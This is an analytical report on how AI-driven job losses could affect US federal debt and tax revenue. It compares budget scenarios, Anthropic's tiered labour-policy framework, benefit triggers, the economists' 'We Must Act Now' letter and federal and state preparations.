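Elmendorf told The Center Square, a news site, that he would start with training and job placement. He would revive Trade Adjustment Assistance, whose authorisation lapsed in 2022, and open it to people who lost their jobs for any reason, since attempts to determine the reason usually fail. In 2021 the programme had $633.6 million and served 107,454 workers, or about $5,900 each. At that rate, helping 4.5 million people would cost about $27 billion a year, less than 0.1 percent of GDP. Generous wage insurance for all ages would cost several times more, but that is still small compared with the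 debt figures in these scenarios.

### Permanent displacement and the tax rate on capital

In the permanent-displacement scenario, the economy grows twice as much extra as in the others, and yet debt falls by the same 49 points. The reason is that all the new income goes to capital, which the government taxes more lightly. This is the tax erosion that the IMF's participants described, and Dynan and colleagues put numbers on it in steps:

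1. New investment that only just covers its costs faces a tax rate of about 10 percent, a rough average of 6 percent on equipment and 21 percent on buildings.
2. Older assets and unusually high profits face 28 percent. The company pays 21 percent, and its owners pay about 9 percent of what is left.
3. If half of AI's capital income is of each kind, the average is 19 percent. An allowance for tax evasion brings it down to 15 percent.

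If workers in the top fifth shared the gains with owners, the tax rate would be 25.9 percent. Debt would then fall by 94 points, to about 81 percent of GDP, which is lower than today. The difference in tax rates changes the debt by 45 points of GDP.

The result depends heavily on the half-and-half split in the third step, which is a guess. If nearly all of AI's capital income were unusually high profit, because a few firms dominated the market, the tax rate would be about 22 percent after the same allowance for evasion, and most of the 45-point penalty would disappear. A government would therefore want to know how much of AI firms' profit is rent, the kind of profit that the IMF's participants preferred to tax.

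In this scenario, living standards for people who keep their jobs improve only through better public services, and living standards for people who lose their jobs presumably fall. The list of responses is therefore longer.

| Response | How it would help | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidise private jobs | Ending payroll taxes would cut the cost of employing people by about 15 percent | Workers might no longer see Social Security as something they had paid for |
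| Create public jobs | Care for children and older people needs little equipment, and many people can't afford it | Machines may do more of this work too |
| Encourage earlier retirement and shorter weeks | Older workers would free up jobs | It works only if displaced people can do those jobs |
| Pay a universal basic income | Everyone would have some income | $15,000 a year each would cost over $5 trillion, nearly all federal spending apart from defence and interest |
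| Tax capital more | The money could reduce debt or pay for the other responses | Less investment, and some capital would move abroad |
| Own part of the capital | The public would receive profits directly | Someone has to choose, finance and manage the investments |

Congress could tax capital more in several ways. It could raise existing rates and end the rule that lets heirs avoid tax on gains made before they inherited. It could tax wealth, though a federal wealth tax may be unconstitutional. It could tax consumption above a certain amount, which would reach owners when they spent their gains, including gains made before the tax was passed. A tax on computing or AI use, like the one Representative Casar wants, would fall on one industry rather than on capital in general.

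By the end of the thirty years, the extra income is about 26 percent of GDP. If investment didn't fall, raising the tax rate on that income from 15 to 25.9 percent would bring in about 2.8 percent of GDP a year, slightly more than today's primary deficit (the deficit before interest payments) of 2.6 percent.

Public ownership of companies would raise some of the same revenue as a tax. If the government owns a tenth of a company's shares, it gets a tenth of the dividends, much as it would from a tax on them. Dynan and colleagues see two practical advantages to ownership. Selling off a public fund would be harder than cutting a tax rate, which a narrow majority can do. And when companies avoid tax to pay their shareholders more, the government would receive a share of those payments.

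If the government borrows to buy shares for a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), it loses money unless the shares return more than the interest on the debt. A fund that buys only listed companies may miss much of the gain, because unlisted firms now account for 19 percent of US corporate capital, up from 8 percent in 2000. Politicians might also use the fund to reward friends. Congress could instead put shares into individual accounts, which would make people feel like owners but would let some of them sell too early or invest badly.

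### Growth alone

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that 3 percent growth would be enough to grow out of the debt. AEI, a think tank, notes that the administration also forecasts 3 percent growth, while CBO forecasts 1.8 percent. In October, CBO director Phillip Swagel said the growth needed was roughly 5 to 6 percent. Ma reports his figure alongside the Penn Wharton Budget Model's estimate of 3.5 to 4 percent.

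Swagel's figure follows from simple arithmetic. With debt at 100 percent of GDP and an interest rate of 4 to 5 percent, interest adds 4 to 5 percent of GDP to the debt each year, and the primary deficit adds another 2.6 percent. GDP in dollars therefore has to grow by about 7 to 8 percent a year to hold the debt-to-GDP ratio steady, or 5 to 6 percent after inflation. Bessent's 3 percent growth, or about 5 percent including inflation, would hold the ratio steady only if the average interest rate were about 2.4 percent or the primary deficit shrank.

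But in the version of permanent displacement where debt drops to 81 percent, GDP grows only about one point a year faster than in the baseline. Swagel calls for growth of 5 to 6 percent, mostly because his calculation keeps the primary deficit where it is, while Dynan and colleagues let spending lag behind incomes for thirty years. I think Swagel's assumption is closer to how Congress behaves, though requiring the debt to stabilise immediately is stricter than necessary.

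### What to adopt now

Dynan and colleagues don't choose between the long-run responses. For the near term, they compare waiting for clearer evidence with acting now as a kind of insurance. Waiting would let Congress target its policies better, but much of the debate over Chinese imports came after the damage had set in. In the permanent-displacement scenario, waiting could also give the people who gained most time to become powerful enough to block a response.

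The insurance would consist of policies that are useful in several scenarios and that Congress could expand later. Their two examples are a limited, modernised TAA and modest purchases of shares through a public fund. They think the costs might be low if AI turned out to matter little, because trade and other technologies will still displace workers, but they didn't calculate those costs.

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) is the stronger example because it would help in any scenario with job losses, and probably in a future without much AI. The public fund would be useful mainly if capital's share of income rises a lot, and a fund small enough to be safe would be too small to make much difference. The value of a small fund is that its rules and staff would already be in place.

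They also suggest automatic triggers but don't say where to set them, which matters a lot in these scenarios. If unemployment would otherwise be 4.2 percent, it reaches 5.2 percent in the scenario with new jobs and 6.2 percent after thirty years of permanent displacement. A trigger at 6 percent would never go off in the first case and would take about 27 years in the second, unless an ordinary recession set it off earlier. A trigger based on capital's share of income would work better. If that share starts at 40 percent, permanent displacement would raise it to 45 percent in about a decade.

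### Small effects, sudden losses and missing workers

Dynan and colleagues leave out a scenario in which AI has only small effects because, they say, it would raise no significant new budget issues. That is true, but the budget would still face the existing problem of debt at 175 percent of GDP. Third Way, a think tank, estimates that a small, persistent boost to productivity would reduce debt by about $435 billion by 2035, compared with the $24.4 trillion in total deficits that CBO expects over roughly the same decade.

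The evidence for a larger boost is still mixed. Swagel says CBO has detected faster TFP growth. But Luck, in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, cites a San Francisco Fed measure that removes the effect of working existing staff and machines harder. On that measure, TFP grew 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026.

Sudden job losses are a more serious omission. In these scenarios people lose work over ten or thirty years, whereas in Anthropic's extreme scenario unemployment reaches 11.9 percent by 2030. Benefits would then rise and payroll taxes fall before faster growth had time to compound. Two other groups have looked at this more closely. *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say* (Bove, 2026) describes work by economists at Brookings and the Federal Reserve, who estimate that AI could save $2.2 trillion by 2036 but that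 disruption from AI could cancel more than half of the savings. According to Third Way, the Budget Lab at Yale finds that AI could cut deficits by 1.6 percent of GDP, or 0.8 percent after accounting for labour-market effects. Axios reports that debt levels off in Yale's scenarios only with strong productivity growth and no mass unemployment.

Dynan and colleagues also mention the risk of weak demand but don't pursue it. If Citrini Research were even partly right about that risk, the GDP figures in the table would be too high.

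The scenarios also assume that losing workers doesn't reduce output. In the scenario with new jobs, other people work longer hours or become more skilled. In permanent displacement, extra capital fills the gap. If nothing made up for the lost workers, losing 1 percent of them would lower output by roughly 0.6 percent, because workers receive about 60 percent of income. Losing 4.5 million workers, or 2.7 percent, would lower GDP by about 1.6 percent. That is small compared with a gain of 16 percent after thirty years, but it is almost a third of the 5 percent gain after ten years, when all of these job losses have happened. Losing 14 million would lower GDP by up to 5 percent, compared with a gain of 35 percent.

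The scenarios don't include the cost of supporting displaced workers either. Paying 14 million people $15,000 a year would cost $210 billion, or about 0.7 percent of today's GDP. If this spending rose evenly to that share of GDP over thirty years, it would add about 10 percentage points to the debt-to-GDP ratio before interest, leaving most of the 49-point gain. A universal basic income at the same rate, without new taxes, would use up the gain in about three years. The government can therefore probably afford to support people who lose their jobs if the losses are gradual, but it's much less clear that it can afford to share the gains with everyone without taxing capital more.

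### AI in CBO's forecasts and in Congress

CBO's first report on the subject, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy and the Federal Budget* (2024), described how AI could affect the budget. It followed a discussion with outside experts at the House Budget Committee (2024), which called it a "top-line, qualitative look". By January 2026, CBO (2026) was listing the adoption of generative AI among the factors supporting growth in 2027 and 2028. The 0.1-point estimate came a month later. According to Quartz's *Trump's tariffs amount to self-inflicted blows that will drag down the economy*, CBO explained that firms take years to build such technology into their work. CBO also acknowledged that AI might have a larger effect than estimated or merely keep innovation going at its usual pace.

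CBO's *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios for the Economy and the Budget* (2025) has eight scenarios, and Dynan and colleagues took from it their estimates of how growth affects the budget. CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* (2026) has four scenarios that increase deficits by $166 billion to $379 billion over ten years. Those increases are at most 1.6 percent of the projected total deficit, so these four scenarios test the budget against much milder shocks than permanent displacement.

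Members of Congress can ask CBO for more scenarios. Senator Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Senate Budget Committee, got CBO to update some of its 2025 scenarios in September 2026. In his letter, he asked about the growth of the debt, higher interest rates and what it would take to stabilise the debt. Requesting a scenario with a falling wage share would be an obvious next step.

Elmendorf said in July that he had seen no sign of Congress grappling with AI's effect on taxes and spending. A bipartisan bill that would make companies report layoffs caused by AI had been stuck in a Senate committee since November. Elmendorf would assume a bigger boost from AI than CBO does, though he doubts anyone can know the right number.

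CBO's next forecasts are due in early 2027. Swagel says they will account for AI and show stronger growth, but not enough to fix the deficit. The debt forecast could also depend on whether CBO changes its assumption that wages stay at 42 percent of GDP. Under permanent displacement, who receives the extra income made a 45-point difference to the debt.

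## Policy plans matched to the size of the disruption

Dynan and colleagues suggested automatic triggers for helping displaced workers but didn't say where to set them. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for US policy on work that gives rough levels, proposing one set of measures for about 5 percent unemployment, another for about 10 percent, and a third for unemployment above the country's historical peaks. A tiered plan like this lets a government prepare for severe disruption without paying for every measure now. It works only if the measures help people and reach them in time.

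### From a menu of ideas to three tiers

Anthropic published its first list of policy ideas, *Preparing for AI's economic impact*, in October 2025. The list has nine ideas, mostly from outside economists and policy experts, sorted by the scenarios they suit. The company said they weren't necessarily its own positions.

| Scenario | Ideas |
|---|---|
| Nearly all scenarios | Grants for employers who train staff; tax breaks for training; closing corporate tax loopholes; faster permits for data centres and power |
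| Moderate: measurable wage declines and job losses | Help for displaced workers, modelled on Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA); taxes on computing or on tokens |
| Fast: possibly dramatic job losses | Public funds that own stakes in AI; a value-added tax; a low-rate tax on business wealth |

This menu gives no figures for telling a moderate scenario from a fast one, but the June framework does. It starts with three foundations that a government would need in any scenario. The first is measurement, including a requirement that AI companies and other firms report how they use AI and what happens to their workers. The second is a small government unit that would track AI in each sector, stress-test institutions and flag early warnings. The third is delivery, mainly replacing the old computer systems that many states use for unemployment insurance. During the pandemic, those states took months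 to pay emergency extensions and made billions of dollars of improper payments.

| Tier | Unemployment | Main proposal | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5%, with many people changing jobs | An investment account for every American | Wage insurance, easier entry to licensed occupations, tax credits for firms that move staff into new roles, training grants, job-matching platforms |
| 2 | About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance | Help for the worst-hit industries, basic payments for people without benefits, rules on the pace of displacement |
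| 3 | Above historical peaks | Long-term income support that moves towards a flat rate | More public jobs in care and teaching; possible new taxes, universal basic income and public wealth funds |

Anthropic makes its firmest recommendations in the first two tiers. For the third, it names possible policies but says it isn't ready to advocate specific ones. It also distinguishes a temporary shock from a lasting fall in demand for human work. If the fall is lasting, some Tier 1 and 2 measures could do harm by tying income more closely to having a job. A tax credit for keeping staff, for example, makes sense if the firm will need them again in two years.

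Under the framework, people who can't find a first job get training and an investment account in Tier 1, but no basic payments until Tier 2. Yet the clearest sign of trouble so far is weak hiring of young people in exposed occupations, and it has appeared while national unemployment is low. In *No-Regrets Bets* (Fain, 2026), the workforce policy expert Rachel Lipson wants help for early-career workers even if AI's effect on jobs turns out to be limited. The payments for people who can't find a first job therefore seem to fit better in Tier 1.

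### What would move policy up a tier

Anthropic uses the unemployment rate as the main trigger because people understand it and the government measures it regularly. It would also watch labour force participation, underemployment, wages and the labour share, but it gives no thresholds for these measures. It also doesn't say how long unemployment would have to stay at 10 percent or who would decide that a new tier had begun.

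The third threshold is particularly unclear because it depends on which past peak in unemployment is used. US unemployment peaked at about 25 percent in 1933, 10.8 percent in 1982 and 14.8 percent in April 2020. In the extreme scenario that Anthropic's own institute published three months after the policy plan, unemployment reaches 11.9 percent, which is Tier 3 if the relevant peak is 1982 and Tier 2 if it is either of the others.

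The choice matters because new taxes to replace lost revenue from wages appear only in Tier 3. In the extreme scenario the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent, so a government that looked only at unemployment might leave taxes unchanged while its main tax base shrank. If wages in that scenario adjusted immediately, unemployment would hardly rise and policy based on it would stay in Tier 1, although cognitive workers' pay would be 42 percent below the no-AI path. The result would be similar under the forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected for rapid AI progress, in which participation changes much more than unemployment.

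Giving each policy its own trigger would easily fix this. Unemployment is a reasonable trigger for unemployment benefits, but the labour share would suit tax reform better, and hiring rates for young people would suit policies that help with first jobs.

### Anthropic's interest in the plan

Two of Anthropic's choices happen to suit a company that sells AI. Its 2025 menu included faster permits for data centres in nearly all scenarios, so the company would get them even if workers needed no help. The menu also listed taxes on AI use for moderate disruption, but by June 2026 Anthropic had moved them to the most severe tier.

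The second change has an innocent explanation. A government can reasonably borrow to support people through a temporary slump, so it needs permanent new revenue only if the disruption lasts. Anthropic also acknowledged in 2025 that such taxes would reduce its own revenue and said they deserved serious study. Still, its statement in the June document that it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share" commits it to very little. It could show good faith by naming a tax rate it would accept and the conditions for starting the tax.

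Other parts of the framework go against the company's interest. Anthropic would accept reporting duties for AI companies, and if disruption reached Tier 2, it would support rules that slow displacement. It wants those rules to apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose customers to the rest. The argument is sound, though it means Anthropic needn't slow down until a law makes everyone do so. On the day it released the proposals, the company announced an initial $200 million for research on AI's effects on jobs and the economy, according to WBOC's *Anthropic AI Disruptions*.

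### Sorting by function instead of severity

Brookings, a think tank, described Anthropic as the first leading AI developer to publish an economic policy framework. Brookings' own plan from the same month, *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), sorts policies by function into brakes, steers, buffers and shifts. In the ordinary sense of those words, Anthropic's rules on the pace of displacement are a brake, its tax credit for redeploying staff is a steer, and unemployment insurance is a buffer.

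Anthropic's plan introduces its policies in an odd order. It waits to slow AI until unemployment is around 10 percent, but doing so would be most useful earlier, before millions of people have lost their jobs. However, acting early means relying on a forecast, and if the forecast is wrong, the country gives up growth for nothing. Buffers don't have this problem, since unemployment insurance, for example, costs little while few people claim it.

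A third approach is to stop arguing about severity and pass measures that would help now. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank that studies inequality, takes this view in *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (November 2026). It accepts that nobody knows how fast or how large the job losses will be, but calls this "no excuse" for failing to help workers today. I think that is right for measures like better benefit systems. The argument is weaker for measures that are expensive or hard to reverse, and a tiered plan is useful for those.

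### How well the programmes work

**Wage insurance** tops up the pay of displaced workers who take a lower-paid job. The best American evidence for it comes from the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) version for older workers. It raised the probability of employment by 8 to 17 percent and largely paid for itself, according to AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026).

A subsidy can pay for itself if it gets people back to work sooner. Suppose someone who earned $50,000 takes a job at $40,000, and the government pays half the difference for two years, or $10,000 in total. Each week the worker spends on unemployment benefits costs the government about $480 in payments, at half the old wage, and about $150 in lost tax, at 20 percent of the new one. The government therefore breaks even if the subsidy gets the worker into the job about 16 weeks earlier. Some recipients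 would have taken the job just as soon without the subsidy, so the average across all recipients has to be about 16 weeks.

Anthropic notes that studies of similar wage insurance schemes in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. A more basic concern is that wage insurance only helps people who find another job. Workers displaced by trade could look for one in the rest of the economy, but AI might reduce openings in many occupations at once.

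**Extended unemployment benefits** have stronger evidence for use in a slump. Anthropic cites research on the 2008 recession and the pandemic finding that extensions did little to discourage job search and helped families keep up essential spending. Other research it cites found that spending drops sharply when benefits run out. The small effect on job search makes sense when vacancies are scarce, because if one person searches less, somebody else fills the job. The spending findings are also relevant to Citrini Research's scenario, in which laid-off professionals cut their spending and cause a crash.

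The evidence is less informative about a long boom in which AI has made certain skills unwanted, because someone might then spend an extra six months looking for a kind of job that isn't coming back. Anthropic's Tier 3 plan would gradually move everyone on long-term support to the same basic amount, partly because it is hard to justify basing payments on old salaries for years.

**Retraining** has a mixed record, as Dynan and colleagues also found. Anthropic favours short courses tied to particular employers and industries, and these have raised participants' incomes significantly. Career counselling and job search help have modest positive effects. The successful courses prepare people for jobs that employers are trying to fill now, so designing them requires knowing which jobs those are. AI Frontiers points out that it is still unclear which industries displaced workers should train for.

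American Compass, a conservative think tank, contributed a grant proposal to the 2025 menu that partly avoids this problem. The grant would pay employers perhaps $10,000 a year for creating formal trainee positions, so the training comes with a job. It would work less well in a severe downturn, when few employers would want trainees even with the grant.

Tax credits for keeping workers aim to prevent layoffs. The best-known similar policy is Germany's *Kurzarbeit*, in which the state tops up the pay of people whose employers cut their hours instead of dismissing them. AI Frontiers credits it with helping Germany avoid rising unemployment in the 2008 crisis, but wrongly presents it as wage insurance. Anthropic says that subsidies like these can preserve jobs during a shock, but that they can also prop up unproductive firms and attract fraud.

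**Universal payments** would reach even graduates who never got a first job, but Dynan and colleagues calculated that the payments would be very expensive. Anthropic mentions a universal basic income only as a possibility for Tier 3.

The investment accounts in Tier 1 are a slower version of the same idea. The government would set up an account for each person and put in money or shares, possibly including shares in AI companies. At a return of 5 percent after inflation, $1,000 grows to about $4,300 in thirty years but only to about $1,160 in three. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts wouldn't cushion job losses in the near term. They belong in Tier 1 because they need time to grow, and a government that waited until Tier 3 to set them up would be much too late.

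### Waiting for job losses and the cost of delay

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review from April, argue that different policies should respond to different evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI can do, because a dangerous capability matters as soon as it exists. Labour-market policy can respond to observed job losses, wages and productivity. A government that waits for these avoids building a large programme around a forecast that turns out to be wrong, and forecasts of AGI have a poor record. (Language models, including one of Anthropic's, wrote most of the review's first draft under the direction of human researchers, who checked and revised it.)

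Waiting is a problem because every step takes time. Suppose unemployment is 4.5 percent in December 2027 and AI then raises it by a quarter of a percentage point each month. A worker laid off at the start of January 2028 gets the usual 26 weeks of unemployment benefits, which run out at the start of July.

Suppose that an extension of benefits depends on the three-month average unemployment rate reaching 6.5 percent. It does so in September, and the figure comes out in early October. If Congress then takes four months to pass a law and states take another three to reprogramme their systems, the first payments arrive in May 2029. By then unemployment is nearly 9 percent, and the worker has gone ten months without benefits.

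| Rule for extending benefits | Data cross the threshold | First payments | Months without benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress acts after the average reaches 6.5% | October 2028 | May 2029 | 10 |
| Automatic when the average reaches 6.5% | October 2028 | November 2028 | 4 |
| Automatic when the average has risen by half a point | April 2028 | May 2028 | None |
| Automatic when the monthly rate reaches 10% | November 2029 | December 2029 | 17 |

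The automatic rules assume modern computer systems that can start paying within a month. The last row shows what would happen if a government took the 10 percent in Anthropic's second tier literally. Anthropic probably doesn't intend that, since it also wants automatic extensions that are the same in every state. The existing Extended Benefits programme has lengthened benefits in states with high unemployment since 1970, but Anthropic criticises it because its triggers can fire late and unevenly. Congress has repeatedly had to add emergency extensions.

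A more sensitive trigger will sometimes go off in an ordinary recession. That hardly matters for unemployment benefits, because the money still goes only to people who have been out of work for months, and they need it whatever the cause. A false alarm would do much more harm if it led to a new tax on AI or restrictions on its use.

The example also assumes a steady rise. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that up to 90 percent of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession. Firms may put off layoffs in good times and then make several years' worth at once. If job losses came that suddenly, months of delay would affect far more people.

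Training takes even longer. If a college needs two years to hire instructors, design a course and teach the first class, a decision in October 2028 produces its first graduates in late 2030. Sarma and colleagues think economic policy can follow the data, but because of such delays they don't recommend simply waiting. Funding better unemployment insurance, adding training places and creating benefits that workers keep when they change jobs can take years of legislative and administrative work. They want governments to set up these programs before the losses appear and decide later how much to use them.

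A gradual policy response depends on disruption taking years and on displaced workers eventually finding other work. If AI quickly automated a wide range of office work, job losses could be sudden, and comparable jobs might not appear soon enough for retraining to help. Some heads of AI companies expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. If they are right, many of the preparations wouldn't be ready in time.

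Sarma and colleagues are wary of "trip wires" that would change policy automatically when AI reaches a certain capability. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests that researchers expected to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy much. People dispute what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can foresee. Sarma and colleagues prefer triggers that make officials reconsider their plans, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks.

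Their caution applies much less to benefits. People can agree on the unemployment rate more easily than on whether AI can do research, and the response, more weeks of payments, is simple enough to write into law beforehand. So I would make income support automatic and leave taxes and limits on AI to Congress, with a fixed date for reviewing the evidence.

### The economists' letter and its critics

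The economists' open letter of July 2026, "We Must Act Now", is the best-known call to prepare early. Its original signatories included 16 Nobel laureates (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026), and within days it had nearly 2,000 signatories (Axios, *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*, 2026). The letter says that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did. It asks economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study this and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing people.

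Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, said that steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt but AI may give them only a few years. In his view, waiting for certainty "means arriving too late". The worked example above supports acting early on benefits and training, but it doesn't show that anyone knows how to steer the technology.

Critics focus on this point. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected that policymakers would be acting before they knew what they were doing, and said that the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. Noah Smith, who also criticised Citrini Research's essay, declined to sign. He argues in his Noahpinion post *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this* that inventors can't tell in advance whether a technology will replace workers or help them. For instance, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that human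 radiologists would be gone within a few years, but hospitals then hired more of them at higher pay.

Daron Acemoglu, who helped revise the letter before signing it, replies that the industry is already steering AI's development. In his view, companies that aim for AGI are pursuing "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work", so leaving them alone isn't neutral. This is a fair answer to Cochrane, but it doesn't address Smith's objection that an expert panel would be guessing. That objection applies less to policies that reward firms for what they do with their staff, such as Anthropic's tax credit, than to policies that tell laboratories what to invent, because officials can see whether a firm kept its workers.

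Smith also suggests that doing nothing might be the right economic policy, because employment rates for young adults and for people aged 25 to 54 are about the same as before ChatGPT. These rates are good evidence against a wave of job losses so far, but weak evidence about the future, since both mild and severe scenarios start with years of little disruption.

People who disagree widely could all sign the letter because it names no policies. Of 16 leading economists who spoke to the Wall Street Journal in June, eight expected AI to cause no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected growth, according to a report quoted in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who didn't sign the letter, says that economists' five measures of exposure to AI disagree most where the stakes are highest, according to The Next Web's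 *200 economists just admitted they can’t see*. A policy trigger based on "exposed" occupations would therefore depend on which measure was chosen.

The political scientist Karpf, in *On the strategic function of anodyne statements*, dismisses the letter as a request for research funding that also helps the AI industry keep its story in the news. Anthropic and OpenAI staff signed it, and Korinek is on leave at Anthropic. But Acemoglu has long doubted the industry's claims, so publicity can't fully explain the letter.

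*Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, from the newsletter geekway, rewrites the letter's last sentence to ask for the ability to respond quickly and effectively, and drops the call to steer AI. Most of the three foundations in Anthropic's framework would fit this version. Supporters and critics of the letter could therefore agree on better data and faster benefit systems, even if they disagreed about where AI should go.

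### What American governments have done

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the Department of Labor several tasks that resemble those foundations. The main one was to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub to analyse AI's effect on jobs and carry out scenario planning. The plan also proposed funding rapid retraining for people displaced by AI and testing new ways into entry-level jobs.

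Nine months later, in April 2026, the hub still hadn't opened. The department's chief innovation officer, Taylor Stockton, said it would launch in "the coming months", according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026). The hub's scenarios should cover "a range of potential AI impact levels". Stockton put more emphasis on evidence of what is already happening and complained that there was too much speculation about what AI may do. His concern is understandable, but scenario planning has to consider what AI may do.

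By July, the web page for the Department of Labor's *AI workforce hub* listed 41 organisations that had promised to share data or insights, including OpenAI, Google, LinkedIn and Walmart, but not Anthropic. The page still described the hub in the future tense and showed no scenarios. The private data could be valuable because job sites and payroll firms can see changes in hiring well before the unemployment rate moves. *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts*, by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, suggests how the hub could collect and analyse data often enough for policymakers to respond quickly.

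The Department of Labor also signed an agreement with the National Science Foundation in April to help set up state hubs for AI readiness. The foundation is making up to $224 million available for the wider programme, which gives workers and businesses access to AI tools and training.

*AI Workforce PREPARE Act* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and bills, describes a Senate bill to improve forecasts of AI's effect on work, collect data on AI adoption and make firms disclose AI-related layoffs. Congress hadn't passed it by February 2026. In July, two senators, one from each party, were still pressing for better data, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026).

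These federal efforts would improve measurement and training, but none of them changes how long a laid-off worker can claim benefits or sets a trigger for extra help. Much the same is true of the British government's answers to Parliament.

Some states are instead working with RAISE US, a private nonprofit with more than $500 million to spend. Its founders are the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, a Democrat, and the former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb, a Republican. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that the group is starting with Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. The group will test training programmes and ways to connect schools with employers, and is exploring tax changes that would encourage firms to keep people in work. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. Four states trying different approaches could produce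 the evidence on retraining that is missing now, provided they compare participants with similar people who didn't take part.

Raimondo also leads a commission with Paul Ryan, the former Republican Speaker of the House. According to Urban Institute's *Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce*, the commission plans to write policy "playbooks" for several possible AI futures and finish them within a year, in time to influence presidential candidates' platforms.

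The task force that SCSP runs with Nvidia finished first. Its final report, published on 2 December 2026, makes 19 recommendations on labour data, access to AI, education, support for workers and sharing the gains. EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026) reports that governments, companies and others are meant to design or carry them out, ideally within 12 to 24 months. Layoffs in the worked example begin in January 2028, so a government that took the full 24 months would finish eleven months after the first workers lost their jobs.
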